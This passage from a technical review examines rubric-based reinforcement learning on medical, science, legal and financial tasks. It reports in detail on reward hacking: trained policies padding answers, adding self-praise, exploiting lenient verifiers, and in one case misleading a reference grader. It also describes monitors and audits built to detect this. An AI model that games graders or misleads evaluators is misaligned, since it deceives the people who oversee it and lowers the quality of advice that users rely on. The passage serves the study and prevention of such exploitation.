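The incentive was visible before training, when the researchers edited the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and graded them again. Naming a relevant item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points out of 100. Deleting the key recommendation lowered the reward by only 0.9 points, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it.

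They then varied the reward to find out what caused the fall. Each trained model's score is an average over three runs.

| Reward used in training | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained policy) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, critical criteria tripled | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Weighted sum, half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Same criteria in groups that must hold together | 34.9 | 33.8 |
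| One holistic score based on the whole rubric | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |

Changing the weights did not help, and making the answers 42 percent shorter barely helped. Penalising the model for drifting from a reference copy of itself raised appropriateness to 49.3, but only when the penalty was strong enough to prevent most of the learning. Conventional training on example answers from the same rubric collection raised appropriateness to 66.3, so the data did not cause the problem either.

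Grouping the criteria without rewording them recovered about a third of the loss. A group earned its points only if the answer met every criterion in it. ProRubric, the researchers' own method, rewrites each group as a short description of what a good answer achieves, with a failure clause that cancels the group's points if, for example, the answer delays urgent care. All-or-nothing marks do not seem to be essential, because giving each group partial credit on a four-level scale worked about as well. In all the better rewards, no criterion earns points entirely by itself.

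None of these rewards restored appropriateness to the untrained model's level while coverage kept rising. ProRubric still adds up the points for its two to five groups, so extra material can raise the score.

The size of the fall in appropriateness depends on which language model judged it. The main judge agreed with physicians slightly less than physicians agree with each other. With a judge from the same family as the training grader, the fall was much smaller, from 78.0 to 69.8. But two judges given no rubric also preferred the untrained model's medical answers, in 66 and 94 percent of the pairs where their preference was consistent.

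The effect also varies by field. On a common measure of appropriateness, training with a weighted sum lowered scores by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but raised them by 16.0 in creative and other writing. In medicine, a policy could earn points just by mentioning things. The science criteria required derivations, and grouping them word for word helped little. The paper doesn't cover law, but legal rubrics contain both kinds of criterion. A policy can earn the points for citing *Glik v. Cunniffe* by naming the case, but it needs more than a mention to earn the points for the loan memo's justification.

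### Gates, vetoes and caps

Instead of grouping criteria, a developer can make some of them indispensable. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, label each criterion essential or additional and multiply the weighted sum by a gate, m:

$$r = m \sum_k w_k s_k$$

Here $s_k$ is the score on criterion k. The gate is 0 if the answer fails any essential criterion or only partly meets two of them, and 1 otherwise, so additional criteria count only when the gate is 1. The researchers used this reward to train a model on questions about images. It scored 0.8 to 1.7 points higher on average than a model trained only on whether the final answer was right, but the two rewards differed in several other ways, so we can't attribute the gain to the gate.

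*CARE* (2026) uses a similar veto against known tricks. An answer that breaks any one of its special constraints gets zero reward. *RUBAS* (2026), which trains AI agents to act safely, has a milder rule. An answer that violates a non-negotiable criterion gets a penalty score for that dimension of quality but keeps its points for the others. Another mild option is to cap the score, so a memo without a justification might keep its other points, but only up to 4 out of 20.

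All of these methods make the verifier's mistakes do more harm. If the memo had to meet all five of its criteria, and the verifier judged each one correctly 90 percent of the time, independently of the others, a perfect memo would pass only 59 percent of the time.

Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating False Credit Propagation*, propose a softer gate for criteria that depend on each other. A justification that rests on a misquoted definition of "earnings", for example, should not earn full credit. If p is the verifier's score for the dependent criterion and u its score for the prerequisite, the credit is

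$$p\,\bigl(u + (1-u)\lambda\bigr)$$

where λ is the share of credit that survives if the prerequisite fails. The researchers set it to 0.6 for weak prerequisites and 0.2 for strong ones. Suppose the verifier scores the justification 0.9 and the accuracy of the quotation 0.4. A weighted sum ignores the connection and gives the justification 0.9. A hard gate with a threshold of 0.5 gives it nothing, even though the verifier is unsure about the quotation. The soft gate with a strong prerequisite gives it 0.47.

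The researchers compared the three approaches in training, including on PLawBench, the set of Chinese legal tasks. The table shows the average PLawBench scores over three runs.

| Policy | Weighted sum | Hard gates | Soft gates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 7 billion parameters | 68.4 | 65.0 | 75.2 |
| Llama, 8 billion parameters | 69.5 | 66.7 | 76.9 |

Hard gates did worse than no gates in both medicine and writing. In human-labelled cases where the answer met the prerequisite, hard gates kept only 23 percent of the credit due for the dependent criterion, while soft gates kept 65 percent. The dependencies must also be correct. In the medical test, linking criteria at random scored slightly below the plain weighted sum.

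Lv and colleagues note that their method can't represent alternatives. A developer would have to put the loan memo's two defensible readings in a single criterion, as the memo's rubric already does. The study's human reviewers judged how well answers seemed to fit the rubric, not whether the law in them was correct.

### Which design suits the loan memo?

Separate criteria work better when the verifier judges single points much more reliably than whole answers, and when each point is useful without the others. One example is extracting the figures and clause numbers from a loan agreement. A correct debt figure is useful even if the clause number in the memo is wrong, and padding doesn't raise the score.

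Criteria that are useful only together belong in one group. In the memo, the warning about the lenders and the recommendation could be grouped, because a client needs to know the risk before acting on the advice. A single score based on the whole rubric suits work whose quality depends on how the parts fit together, provided the verifier is strong. It can penalise a memo for burying its recommendation on page six, a flaw that separate criteria may miss. Gunjal and colleagues got their best overall results with this design, but a single score makes it harder to see why a memo lost points.

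A gate is safest on a criterion that is essential and easy to judge. The ratio qualifies if the gate tolerates rounding, because a program checks it. The justification is just as essential but much harder to judge. With the cap of 4 points, a memo missing only its justification would score 0.2 instead of 0.5, well below a memo with only a justification. But if the verifier wrongly rejected the justification in a perfect memo, the reward would fall from 1 to 0.2 rather than to 0.5. The cap therefore makes sense only if lawyers have checked the verifier's error rates on that criterion.

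Whichever design developers choose, they should keep some criteria out of the reward and use them to check whether the memos are really improving. For example, a lawyer could read a few memos from each stage of training and judge only whether the client could act on the first page. In repeat runs of the medical experiment, appropriateness under the weighted sum fell from 55.8 to 35.9 in the first 50 of 300 training steps, so a check like this can catch such a decline early enough to stop the run.

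## How do models exploit these graders, and what has reduced it?

A memo can earn undeserved reward because the verifier marks an unmet criterion as met, or because the rubric leaves out something that matters. Better verification helps only with the first fault, since even a verifier that never errs can reward worse work if the rubric is incomplete. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments in medicine and science that measure the two faults separately.

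### How much of the new reward is undeserved?

The Scale AI researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on questions with automatically generated rubrics. In each field, they ran the training once with GPT-4o-mini as the verifier and once with GPT-OSS-120B, which is stronger but costs more to run. Every 25 steps, the model being trained answered 300 test questions, and a panel of three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the answers with the same rubrics. The panel's grades did not affect the reward.

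Their main measure, the exploitation rate, covers only what the policy has just learned. At each check, the researchers take the criteria that the verifier credits now but did not credit at the previous check, and work out how many of them the whole panel rejects:

$$\text{exploitation rate} = \frac{\text{weight of newly credited criteria that all three panel members reject}}{\text{weight of all newly credited criteria}}$$

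Suppose the verifier newly credits a loan memo's justification (10 points), warning (3 points) and clause number (2 points). If the panel unanimously rejects only the justification, it has rejected 10 of the 15 newly credited points, so the rate is 67 percent.

| Verifier | Field | Agreement with panel on the untrained model's answers | Exploitation rate during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Medicine | 82.9% | Rose from 39% to 65% |
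| GPT-4o-mini | Science | 75.8% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Medicine | 92.1% | 15% to 21%, no upward trend |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | 92.1% | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

The rise in the rate is better evidence of exploitation than its level. A verifier that errs at random will newly credit some unmet criteria at every check, even if the policy has learned nothing, which may partly explain the steady rates under GPT-OSS-120B. The rate could also rise because genuine improvements run out. But GPT-4o-mini's scores kept rising after the panel's had levelled off, and random mistakes would not cause that.

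HealthBench, the medical test with physicians' rubrics, shows the same split between verifiers. With GPT-4o-mini as verifier, the policy's score rose from 21.4 to 29.3 percent by step 200 and then slipped to 27.7. With GPT-OSS-120B, it reached 31.9 percent and stayed close to that. Larger policies did not reduce exploitation. When the researchers repeated the medical run with 14- and 32-billion-parameter policies and GPT-4o-mini as verifier, the exploitation rate again started near 39 percent and rose by about 25 points.

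The panel can be wrong too. On a separate set of answers graded by medical and science experts, its members had macro F1 scores of 0.79 to 0.81, compared with 0.80 for GPT-OSS-120B and about 0.75 for GPT-4o-mini. Although the scores of these two verifiers differed by only about 0.05, the verifiers behaved very differently once a policy was training against them.

Mahmoud and colleagues also report each verifier's false positives and false negatives, but as shares of all verdicts. These figures can't be used directly to calculate J, the measure of random error, which depends on the share of *unmet* criteria that the verifier accepts. In medicine, GPT-4o-mini's false positives were 10.3 percent of all verdicts, which would be about 15 percent of unmet criteria if 70 percent of the criteria were unmet, and about 34 percent if only 30 percent were.

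### Three recurring mistakes

The four runs produced 53,447 wrongly credited criteria. GPT-5.4 wrote a one-sentence explanation of each error, and a smaller model sorted the explanations by type, so the shares below are approximate.

In 36 percent of cases, the criterion had several parts and the verifier accepted an answer that met only some of them. The loan memo's justification is easy to exploit this way because it has to argue from the contract's wording, argue from the nature of the disputed $10 million, and answer the best argument for the other reading. A memo that quotes the clause and describes the factory closure might get all 10 points without mentioning the lenders' side.

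In another 35 percent, the verifier gave credit for something the answer did not state. For example, a memo that recommends asking for a waiver implies that a breach is serious, but the client still needs to be told what the lenders could do if they refuse. A verifier that infers this warning awards 3 points for it even though the memo never gives it.

In the remaining 29 percent, the verifier matched too loosely, accepting a related concept or merely the right topic. For example, if the rubric asks for the clause that sets the debt limit, the verifier might accept a memo that cites the clause defining "earnings" instead.

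GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these mistakes as GPT-OSS-120B, but the three types occurred in nearly the same proportions for both models, and those proportions hardly changed during training. A developer can therefore use Nagl's test of controlled changes to check for these three types before training starts. Splitting the justification into three criteria would make each part easier to judge, but the criteria would have to be grouped so that an incomplete argument still earned nothing.

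### How soon does a policy find a weakness?

In ordinary training, nobody knows exactly which weaknesses a verifier has. For *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) deliberately introduced one. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on a normal rubric score plus a 0.5 bonus, which a second grader gave whenever an answer had a chosen feature, such as particular words or self-praise. They recorded the score with and without the bonus, so they could see when the two diverged.

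They counted exploitation as starting at the step where the two scores had clearly diverged and the feature had become common among high-scoring answers. The table lists that step for each run.

| Feature that earned the bonus | Instruction following | Medicine |
|---|---|---|
| Phrases of blessing | Never exploited | 68 |
| Particular words | 116 | 91 |
| A set output format | 301 | Never exploited |
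| Praise of its own answer | 478 | 460 |

Within each field, the policy exploited a feature earlier when that feature was already more strongly associated with successful answers. Early in the instruction-following run, the odds of finding self-praise in a successful answer were 0.53 times the odds of finding it in a failed one, while the ratio for the particular words was 1.09. Training for quality probably also reinforces features that accompany it, so the policy produces them more often and receives the bonus more often. This pattern is plausible but tentative, because it comes from only six exploited runs and one small model.

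If this holds for legal work, the most urgent verifier weaknesses are those that good legal writing triggers. Competent memos quote the contract, so a model in training would probably exploit a verifier that overrates long quotations sooner than one that overrates self-praise. Reviewers would also find excessive quotation harder to notice.

Once exploitation began, it usually spread quickly. In five of the six runs, the share of answers with the feature rose by at least 40 percentage points within 100 steps. The exception was the set format, which the model could produce only 66 percent of the time even when asked directly. Exploitation could also lower performance sharply. Training without a bonus raised the medical score from 42.8 to 47.4 percent, but training with the self-praise bonus lowered it to 36.1 percent.

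### Does it help if the grader reasons first?

A grader that reasons before scoring should be harder to fool. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on general user requests. The researchers used GPT-OSS-120B as the reference grader and trained smaller Qwen models to reproduce its scores from 0 to 9. Some of these gave a score immediately, while others reasoned first. The researchers then trained policies against the small graders and had the reference grader score the policies' responses.

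Policies exploited the immediate graders at every grader size from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. Most policies eventually earned top marks from their own grader while their reference scores fell, and larger graders only delayed this. Rubrics written by the reference grader for each request did not prevent the exploitation, although they raised the 14-billion-parameter grader's agreement with the reference from an alpha of 0.878 to 0.897.

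One policy trained against a reasoning grader learned to mislead the reference grader instead of doing what users asked, as the researchers found when they read its answers. The reasoning graders had seemed to solve the problem because policies trained against them earned very high scores from the reference grader, even when the small grader had only 4 billion parameters and an alpha of 0.859. Rewriting the reference grader's instructions several times did not stop the policy from misleading it. The same policy, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, scored 89.6 percent for creative writing on a public benchmark graded by GPT-4.1, ahead of several far more capable models.

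The small reasoning graders were trained partly to copy the reference grader's written reasoning, and may have copied its blind spots too. When the researchers left out that step, the policies fooled only their own graders, as before. The reference grader is also the "strong" verifier in the medical and science runs, so its steady exploitation rate there doesn't show that it is safe in general. Some graders also fail in cruder ways, such as accepting nearly empty answers.

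### When the policy grades itself

A lab can avoid using a separate verifier by letting the policy grade its own answers, as DeepSeek does on some hard-to-verify tasks. Dash and colleagues tried this with their checklist method and no safeguards. The policy's accuracy on IFEval, which tests whether models follow checkable instructions, fell from 73.9 to 55.1 percent in 400 steps while the reward improved. They call this "always-yes collapse" because the grader drifts toward answering yes to every item on every checklist.

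They give two causes. First, the policy and the grader share tendencies, so the grader is likely to be overconfident about the kind of answer the policy tends to write. Second, the two share parameters. With a separate verifier, the policy can raise its reward only by changing its answers. When one model does both jobs, an update can also raise the reward by making the grading more lenient, and ordinary training doesn't favor better answers over more lenient grading.

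The remedy was to keep training the model as a grader while it trained as a policy. The researchers gave it examples with known verdicts, added some of its own recent answers, and penalised "yes" votes on answers that had failed at least one item. With eight votes per item, accuracy reached 77.0 percent, compared with 84 to 85 percent for separate verifiers. The self-grading runs lasted 100 steps and those with separate verifiers 500, so the comparison is uneven. The shorter runs also don't show that the safeguards would have kept working for the 400 steps in which the unprotected version collapsed.

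### When the verifier is right and the rubric is incomplete

Mahmoud and colleagues then tested whether accurate grading was enough. They had the three panel models compare answers from the medical policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B against those from the original, untrained model. The panel models chose the trained policy's answers on 85.8 percent of the questions when given the rubric, but chose the original model's answers on 78.4 percent without it. They also rated several qualities of the answers from 1 to 7 without the rubric.

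| Quality | Original model | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

These ratings depend partly on the graders' instructions, which were to score an answer that lists many items and gets several wrong below a shorter, accurate one. That is a sensible standard for medical advice, but it favours the original model's shorter answers. Models made all of these comparisons, so physicians might have rated the trained policy higher. On HealthBench questions, its overall rating fell by only 0.24.

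The cause was probably how the rubrics were weighted. About 90 percent of the weight went to presence-based criteria, which an answer meets by containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading. Less than 9 percent went to criteria about avoiding errors or other unwanted content. During training, the share of presence-based criteria that the answers met rose from 27.6 to 42.5 percent, while the share of other criteria they met fell from 51.6 to 49.6 percent. The average answer grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters.

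The growth in length also helps explain the errors. As answers to the same question met more presence-based criteria, they tended to make more claims and more incorrect claims, but the proportion of incorrect claims was unrelated to the number of criteria met. The extra errors apparently came from making many more statements rather than from less care with each one. This evidence is correlational, because the researchers did not train a policy on rubrics with a different balance.

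Human-written rubrics can have a similar effect. In *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on such rubrics and tested it on AlpacaEval, where a grader compares a model's answers with a fixed opponent's. Training raised its win rate from 30.0 to 46.4 percent, but the length-corrected rate went from 28.2 to 28.0 percent, so the whole gain seems to have come with longer answers.

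The loan memo's rubric awards all 20 of its points for things the memo includes. A memo could add three pages on market practice and a history of the factory without losing points, and each addition might contain a sentence that a lenient verifier accepts as meeting a criterion. The rubric needs a penalty for statements that neither the accounts nor the agreement supports, and perhaps one for material the client doesn't need. Gates and grouping would not add these penalties, because they only change how the listed criteria combine.

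### Making a verifier harder to exploit

Replacing the verifier had the largest measured effect on verifier mistakes. GPT-OSS-120B wrongly gave credit about a seventh as many times. With it as the verifier, overall quality, as rated without a rubric, fell less than half as much in medicine and about a fifth as much in science. Quality still fell in both fields, as one would expect if the rubrics are part of the problem.

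If a stronger verifier is too expensive, a developer can make the existing one's mistakes harder to exploit reliably. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) leaves out a random 30 to 50 percent of each rubric's criteria at every training step. All answers to a question are graded on the same remaining criteria, so their rewards stay comparable. A trick that satisfies one criterion, such as opening every answer with a tidy summary, then earns a reward only some of the time.

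The arithmetic behind this is simple. Let f be the share of criteria dropped, $w_k$ the weight of criterion k, and $\delta_k$ the amount by which an answer's verdict on it exceeds the group's average. Before the usual rescaling, and if each criterion is dropped independently, the answer's advantage has

$$\text{mean} = (1-f)\sum_k w_k\delta_k, \qquad \text{variance} = f(1-f)\sum_k w_k^2\delta_k^2$$

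Suppose one memo beats its group by 10 points on a single criterion, and another beats it by 1 point on each of ten criteria. With half the criteria dropped, both have an average advantage of 5 points, but the standard deviation is 5 for the first memo and 1.6 for the second. So the policy gets a steadier signal from broad improvement than from a single trick. The researchers offer this as an intuition, not a proven explanation.

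The verifier was GPT-4o-mini, and the outside grader was Claude Sonnet 4.6. The table gives the outside grader's scores, in percent, for an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on test questions from different sources than the training questions. "Late" is the average over steps 400 to 600.

| Criteria dropped at each step | Medicine, best | Medicine, late | Science, best | Science, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
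| None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropout reduced the late decline in scores but didn't stop it. In science, the score fell 16 points from its peak with half the criteria dropped and 21.5 points with none dropped. By then, the answers from the model trained without dropout were mostly repeated headings and placeholder lists, and in science every answer ran to the length limit. The peak scores with and without dropout are close, so a developer who could stop each run at its peak would gain much more from that than from dropout, and would hardly need dropout in medicine.

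Dropping 60 percent of the criteria gave a slightly worse late score in medicine than dropping none. Giving extra weight to the criteria on which answers differed most, which is similar to an idea Yazdani and colleagues found helpful, did even worse, at 27.0 percent. Dropping similar criteria together worked better than dropping them separately. If two criteria reward almost the same thing and each is separately given a 50 percent chance of being dropped, both are dropped only 25 percent of the time. The rest of the time, at least one remains and still rewards the trick.

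The loan memo's rubric is a poor candidate for this method because it has only five criteria, and the justification holds half the points. Whenever that criterion dropped out, group-relative training would rescale the remaining score differences to full strength and train the policy on ratios and clause numbers instead. PRBench's rubrics, with 10 to 30 criteria each, would suit the method better.

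### Finding the gaps in a rubric

A developer can also look for missing criteria before training starts. In *RubricArmor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), one model attacks a rubric by writing an answer that meets every criterion but has a serious defect. If a separate grader confirms the defect, another model revises the rubric. The revision is kept only if the bad answer now loses points and a reviewer finds the other valid criteria intact. The cycle runs for at most seven rounds.

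In their simplest example, a rubric checks only that an answer names Paris as the capital of France, so an answer that also places Paris in Asia gets full marks until the rubric is revised. For the loan memo, the attacking model might meet all five criteria but invent a letter in which the lenders accept the add-back. The revised rubric would then penalise facts with no source.

The researchers tested the rubrics by using them to pick the better of two answers. The repaired rubrics were right 77.1 percent of the time on average, compared with 70.1 percent for rubrics that a model wrote in one step and 74.0 percent for the best competing method. Accuracy fell to 71.7 percent when the attacking model only described possible defects instead of writing out the bad answers. The rubrics hardly grew, so the gain came from better criteria.

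In training on general user requests, the repaired rubrics gave the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons with other model-written rubrics. They raised a 3-billion-parameter model's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval from 15.6 to 24.3 percent, while the next-best result was 22.8. The researchers did not measure exploitation during training, but they treat the gains after length correction as indirect evidence of less reward hacking. The method also depends on the model that confirms the defects. In a legal rubric, that model might mistake a defensible minority reading for an error and write that judgment into the criteria.

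The argument for revising rubrics during training is that nobody can foresee every habit a policy will develop. In Rezaei and colleagues' method, a model compares eight pairs of answers to each question, each pair containing one answer from the current policy and one from an earlier version. It looks for differences that the rubric doesn't cover and turns them into new criteria, typically about eight. Some of these discourage padding, such as one requiring that the response "avoids over-specification and over-enumeration."

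A short proof supports the idea by showing that the error in each training update has an upper bound proportional to the total weight of the missing criteria. Adding the right criteria lowers this bound, but the proof doesn't show that the model will find them.

With added criteria, the AlpacaEval win rate rose from 46.4 to 55.0 percent. The length-corrected rate rose from 28.0 to 30.4 percent, which is the fairer estimate of the gain. On science and mathematics questions with rubrics written by experts, the score rose from 39.2 to 41.5 percent, although that test did not use the added criteria. Criteria that a model drew from single answers instead of pairs did nearly as well there, at 40.9 percent. But they lowered accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, the multiple-choice science test, from 36.2 to 33.6 percent, while criteria drawn from pairs raised it to 38.1 percent.

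### Knowing when to stop

Several of these runs peaked well before the end, so a reliable signal for when to stop would be valuable. The verifier's score can't be that signal because it keeps rising after the peak. A panel of stronger models can, but the outside grader in the dropout experiments cost at least 20 times as much as the verifier.

Mahmoud and colleagues propose a cheaper signal, the self-internalization gap, which needs no grader. They show the policy the rubric, let it write an answer, and then measure how probable the policy finds that same answer with and without the rubric:

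$$\Delta = \text{average of}\;\bigl[\ell(\text{answer} \mid \text{question}) - \ell(\text{answer} \mid \text{question and rubric})\bigr]$$

Here ℓ is the average log-probability per token. If a typical token has a probability of 0.5 with the rubric and 0.4 without it, Δ is about −0.22. A value near zero means that the policy writes much the same without the rubric as with it. That is hard to achieve. In medicine, the untrained model met 75 percent of the rubric by weight when shown it, according to the panel, while the policy trained with GPT-4o-mini never got above about 38 percent without seeing it.

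In all four main runs, Δ peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score. In the medical runs with GPT-4o-mini as the verifier, stopping when Δ peaked would have left the panel score at most 0.13 percent below its best, across three sizes of policy. Stopping when the verifier's score peaked would have left it 0.45 to 1.81 percent below. Δ can show when training against a verifier has stopped improving the policy in useful ways, but it can't show that the rubric is incomplete, because it compares the policy with its own attempt to follow the rubric. With GPT-OSS-120B as the verifier, Δ kept improving to the end of the medical run, even though graders without the rubric came to prefer the original model during that run.

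A model can also search the training records for signs of exploitation. Wang and colleagues built an agent that compares early and late answers, forms a hypothesis about what the policy has learned to exploit, and narrows down when the exploitation began. The agent had access to the questions, rubrics, answers and overall scores, but not to the bonus planted for the policy to exploit. It detected exploitation in all six runs, and its estimates of the starting step were off by 20 steps on average and by 82 in one case. Simpler monitors that examined each step in isolation missed three of the six. Each run had a single planted weakness, which is easier to find than the mixture of weaknesses in a real verifier.

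Expert audits are the most direct check on both faults, and they are affordable if lawyers read only a sample. Reviewing 50 loan memos at each of six points in training, at 20 minutes a memo and $200 an hour, would take 100 hours and cost $20,000. A lawyer can find both faults in the same sample by judging each memo as a whole before seeing the rubric, then checking only the criteria that the verifier has newly credited. The evidence for audits is limited, but one case supports them. Liu, Yu and colleagues read the answers of their highest-scoring policy, which GPT-OSS-120B and GPT-4.1 had both given excellent marks, and found that it was misleading its graders.

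## What has such training achieved in law and finance?

Few groups have published results from training models on legal or financial work, and most of them are companies describing their own products. The gains they report are most credible when the judge that scored the trained model was not involved in setting the training reward, because a model that has only learned to exploit its training grader should improve little when a different judge scores it.

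### Sorting documents as Bridgewater's investors would

Thinking Machines Lab's *Learning to Replicate Expert Judgment in Financial Tasks* (June 2026) describes how researchers at the hedge fund Bridgewater trained a model to do part of an investor's daily reading, which they divided into six tasks. In three, the model judges whether a document is relevant, for example whether a news article matters to a senior investor. In the other three, it finds where the useful part of a document or email ends and the boilerplate starts. Investors find these judgements trivial but struggle to explain them. For example, they would skip an article about Donald Trump's claim to Greenland but read one about a market fall after he threatened new tariffs on China.

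Versions of Gemini, Claude and GPT agreed with the investors on about 50 percent of documents when given only a plain description of each task. Instructions written by the investors raised this to the mid-70s. Offering three labels instead of two helped, because a small company's stock market listing could then be labelled relevant but uninteresting. Automatic prompt optimisation added no further improvement. The best of these models reached 78.2 percent, just short of the 80 percent the investors expected from a system they could trust.

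The researchers first bought training labels from vendors whose staff were not experts, and many of the labels were wrong. Having investors relabel everything would have been expensive, so the researchers trained a model on the vendors' labels, ran it on the same documents, and sent the investors only the cases where the model and the label differed. If a model can't reproduce a label it was trained on, either the case is hard or the label is wrong. This method misses any mistake the vendors made consistently, because the model would learn the mistake and agree with it.

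They then trained Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model, with the group-relative method, presumably rewarding it for matching the label. Accuracy rose from 44.8 to 73.5 percent. Three changes brought it to 84.7 percent. The training program took a batch from each task in turn instead of mixing the tasks, used a different rule for limiting large updates, and penalised the model for drifting from a "teacher":

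$$r = \text{reward} - \beta\,\operatorname{avg}\bigl(\log p_{\text{student}} - \log p_{\text{teacher}}\bigr), \qquad A_i = r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r)$$

The student is the model in training, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The teacher was an earlier copy of the student, and the program replaced it every 20 steps if accuracy on validation documents had reached a new high. This version of the advantage leaves out the division by the standard deviation, so small differences in reward are not magnified. Removing any one of the three changes lowered accuracy to between 72 and 75 percent, about the same as with plain group-relative training.

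The final model made 30 percent fewer mistakes than the best frontier model and cost about a fourteenth as much per task. It was scored against the investors' labels on documents it had not seen, so it could not raise its score by exploiting flaws in a learned verifier. But as The Decoder's *GPT and Claude failed Bridgewater's finance tests* notes, the numbers come from an internal evaluation. Bridgewater's taste shaped both the training labels and the test, so the result shows that a model can learn the firm's judgement but doesn't show whether that judgement is good. The researchers give no figure for how often two investors agree. If that figure were 85 percent, the model would agree with the investors about as often as they agree with each other.

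### Rewarding a model with market returns

Market returns are an objective measure, but over a few days they are mostly luck. In Trade-R1, Sun and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model to read each day's Chinese market news and pick stocks in one of 15 investment styles, such as looking for sustainable dividends. The basic reward was how far those stocks beat the market index over the next ten days, after trading costs.

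A second model checked the reasoning. The news ran to about 30,000 tokens, so a search step first extracted the passages relevant to the chosen stocks. The checker then scored from 0 to 1 whether the passages supported the reasoning, whether the decision followed from the reasoning, and whether the passages supported the decision. In the version the researchers preferred, the average of these scores, s, scales the return, r:

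$$G = \begin{cases} r\,(0.5 + s) & \text{if } r > 0 \\ r\,(2 - s) & \text{if } r \le 0 \end{cases}$$

A gain of 4 percent earns a reward of 5.6 if the reasoning scores 0.9, but only 2.4 if it scores 0.1. A loss of 4 percent brings a penalty of 4.4 with the better reasoning and 7.6 with the worse. Multiplying the return by the reasoning score would wrongly reduce the penalty for a loss when the reasoning was bad. When the researchers tried this, the average reasoning score was 0.71 on profitable picks and 0.58 on losing ones.

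The table shows results for July to October 2025. All the training used Chinese data, so the US figures show whether anything carried over to another market.

| Reward used in training | Return in China | Reasoning score in China | Return in US | Reasoning score in US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 32.6% | 0.90 | 16.9% | 0.77 |
| Return only | 37.6% | 0.44 | 12.6% | 0.66 |
| Return plus a bonus for reasoning | 39.4% | 0.96 | 11.4% | 0.76 |
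| Return scaled by reasoning | 37.8% | 0.97 | 15.3% | 0.78 |
| (Market index, for comparison) | 17.9% | – | 10.4% | – |

Training on returns alone damaged the reasoning. In the Chinese market, it raised the hallucination rate from 1.9 to 22.5 percent, while scaling the return by the reasoning score cut the rate to 0.1 percent. The evidence that training improved the investing is much weaker. In the US, the untrained model earned more than every trained version, although its lead over the best of them is well within the variation between runs. In China, the trained versions earned more than the untrained model but had larger falls in value along the way. In both markets, the index had a better return relative to its volatility than any trained version. The test also covered only four months, during which prices rose.

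The returns were calculated from market prices, so their measurement did not depend on the checker. The reasoning scores, however, appear to come from the same model that supplied part of the reward, and Sun and colleagues acknowledge that longer training might teach the policy to get around the checker. Even in this short run, a worse checker, which read the full news instead of the extracted passages, lowered the return in China to 26.5 percent, below that of the untrained model.

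### A reward from about 100 expert judgements

In *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026) tried to get a lot of use from a small amount of expert time. They work at the investment company Vanguard and had financial search in mind, but their experiments used Natural Questions, a general dataset.

A 1.7-billion-parameter model learned to rewrite questions as search queries. Experts graded about 100 rewrites and explained why some worked better than others. The researchers turned these explanations into a rubric with four criteria, including whether the query kept the question's meaning (35 percent of the weight) and its key names (25 percent). A language model applied the rubric, and its score made up 15 to 45 percent of the reward. The rest came from a program that checked how high passages containing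 the correct answer ranked in the search results.

Before training, the researchers measured how often each reward could distinguish between eight rewrites of the same question. A yes-or-no reward did so for only 6.5 percent of questions, the program's graded score for 41.4 percent, and the combined reward for about 44 percent. The results after training show that a reward that distinguishes answers doesn't necessarily improve them.

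| Method | Questions with a correct passage in the top three results |
|---|---|
| Original question, no rewriting | 71.9% |
| Trained on a yes-or-no reward | 68.0% |
| Trained on the program's graded score | 71.9% |
| Trained on the graded score and the experts' rubric | 74.0% |

The paper's headline gain of up to 6 percent compares the rubric with the yes-or-no reward, which did worse than not rewriting the question. Compared with no rewriting, the rubric's gain is 2.1 points. A program counted the passages, so this gain doesn't depend on the model that applied the rubric. Two outside models that did not see the rubric also rated the final answers slightly higher when training had included it (0.755 out of 1, compared with 0.743 without it).

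### Longer tasks in law, banking and consulting

None of those models had to write anything like the loan memo, but the tasks in Mercor's *Training frontier knowledge work agents* (2026) come closer. Mercor, which supplies expert-made training data, trained models on 1,928 tasks in corporate law, investment banking and management consulting. Each task takes place in a simulated company with dozens of documents and spreadsheets, plus email and chat. Mercor then tested the models on the 480 tasks of its own benchmark, APEX-Agents, which shares no companies or questions with the training set. After training, a 397-billion-parameter Qwen model passed 27.3 percent of the benchmark tasks in one attempt, up from 16.1 percent. A 35-billion-parameter model improved by a similar amount, with its largest gain in corporate law.

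A language model judged the work in both training and testing, so the models may have learned only to score well with that judge. Both models' improvement on Terminal-Bench, a set of computer tasks that a program checks, suggests they learned more than that, but it is weak evidence of the quality of their legal advice.

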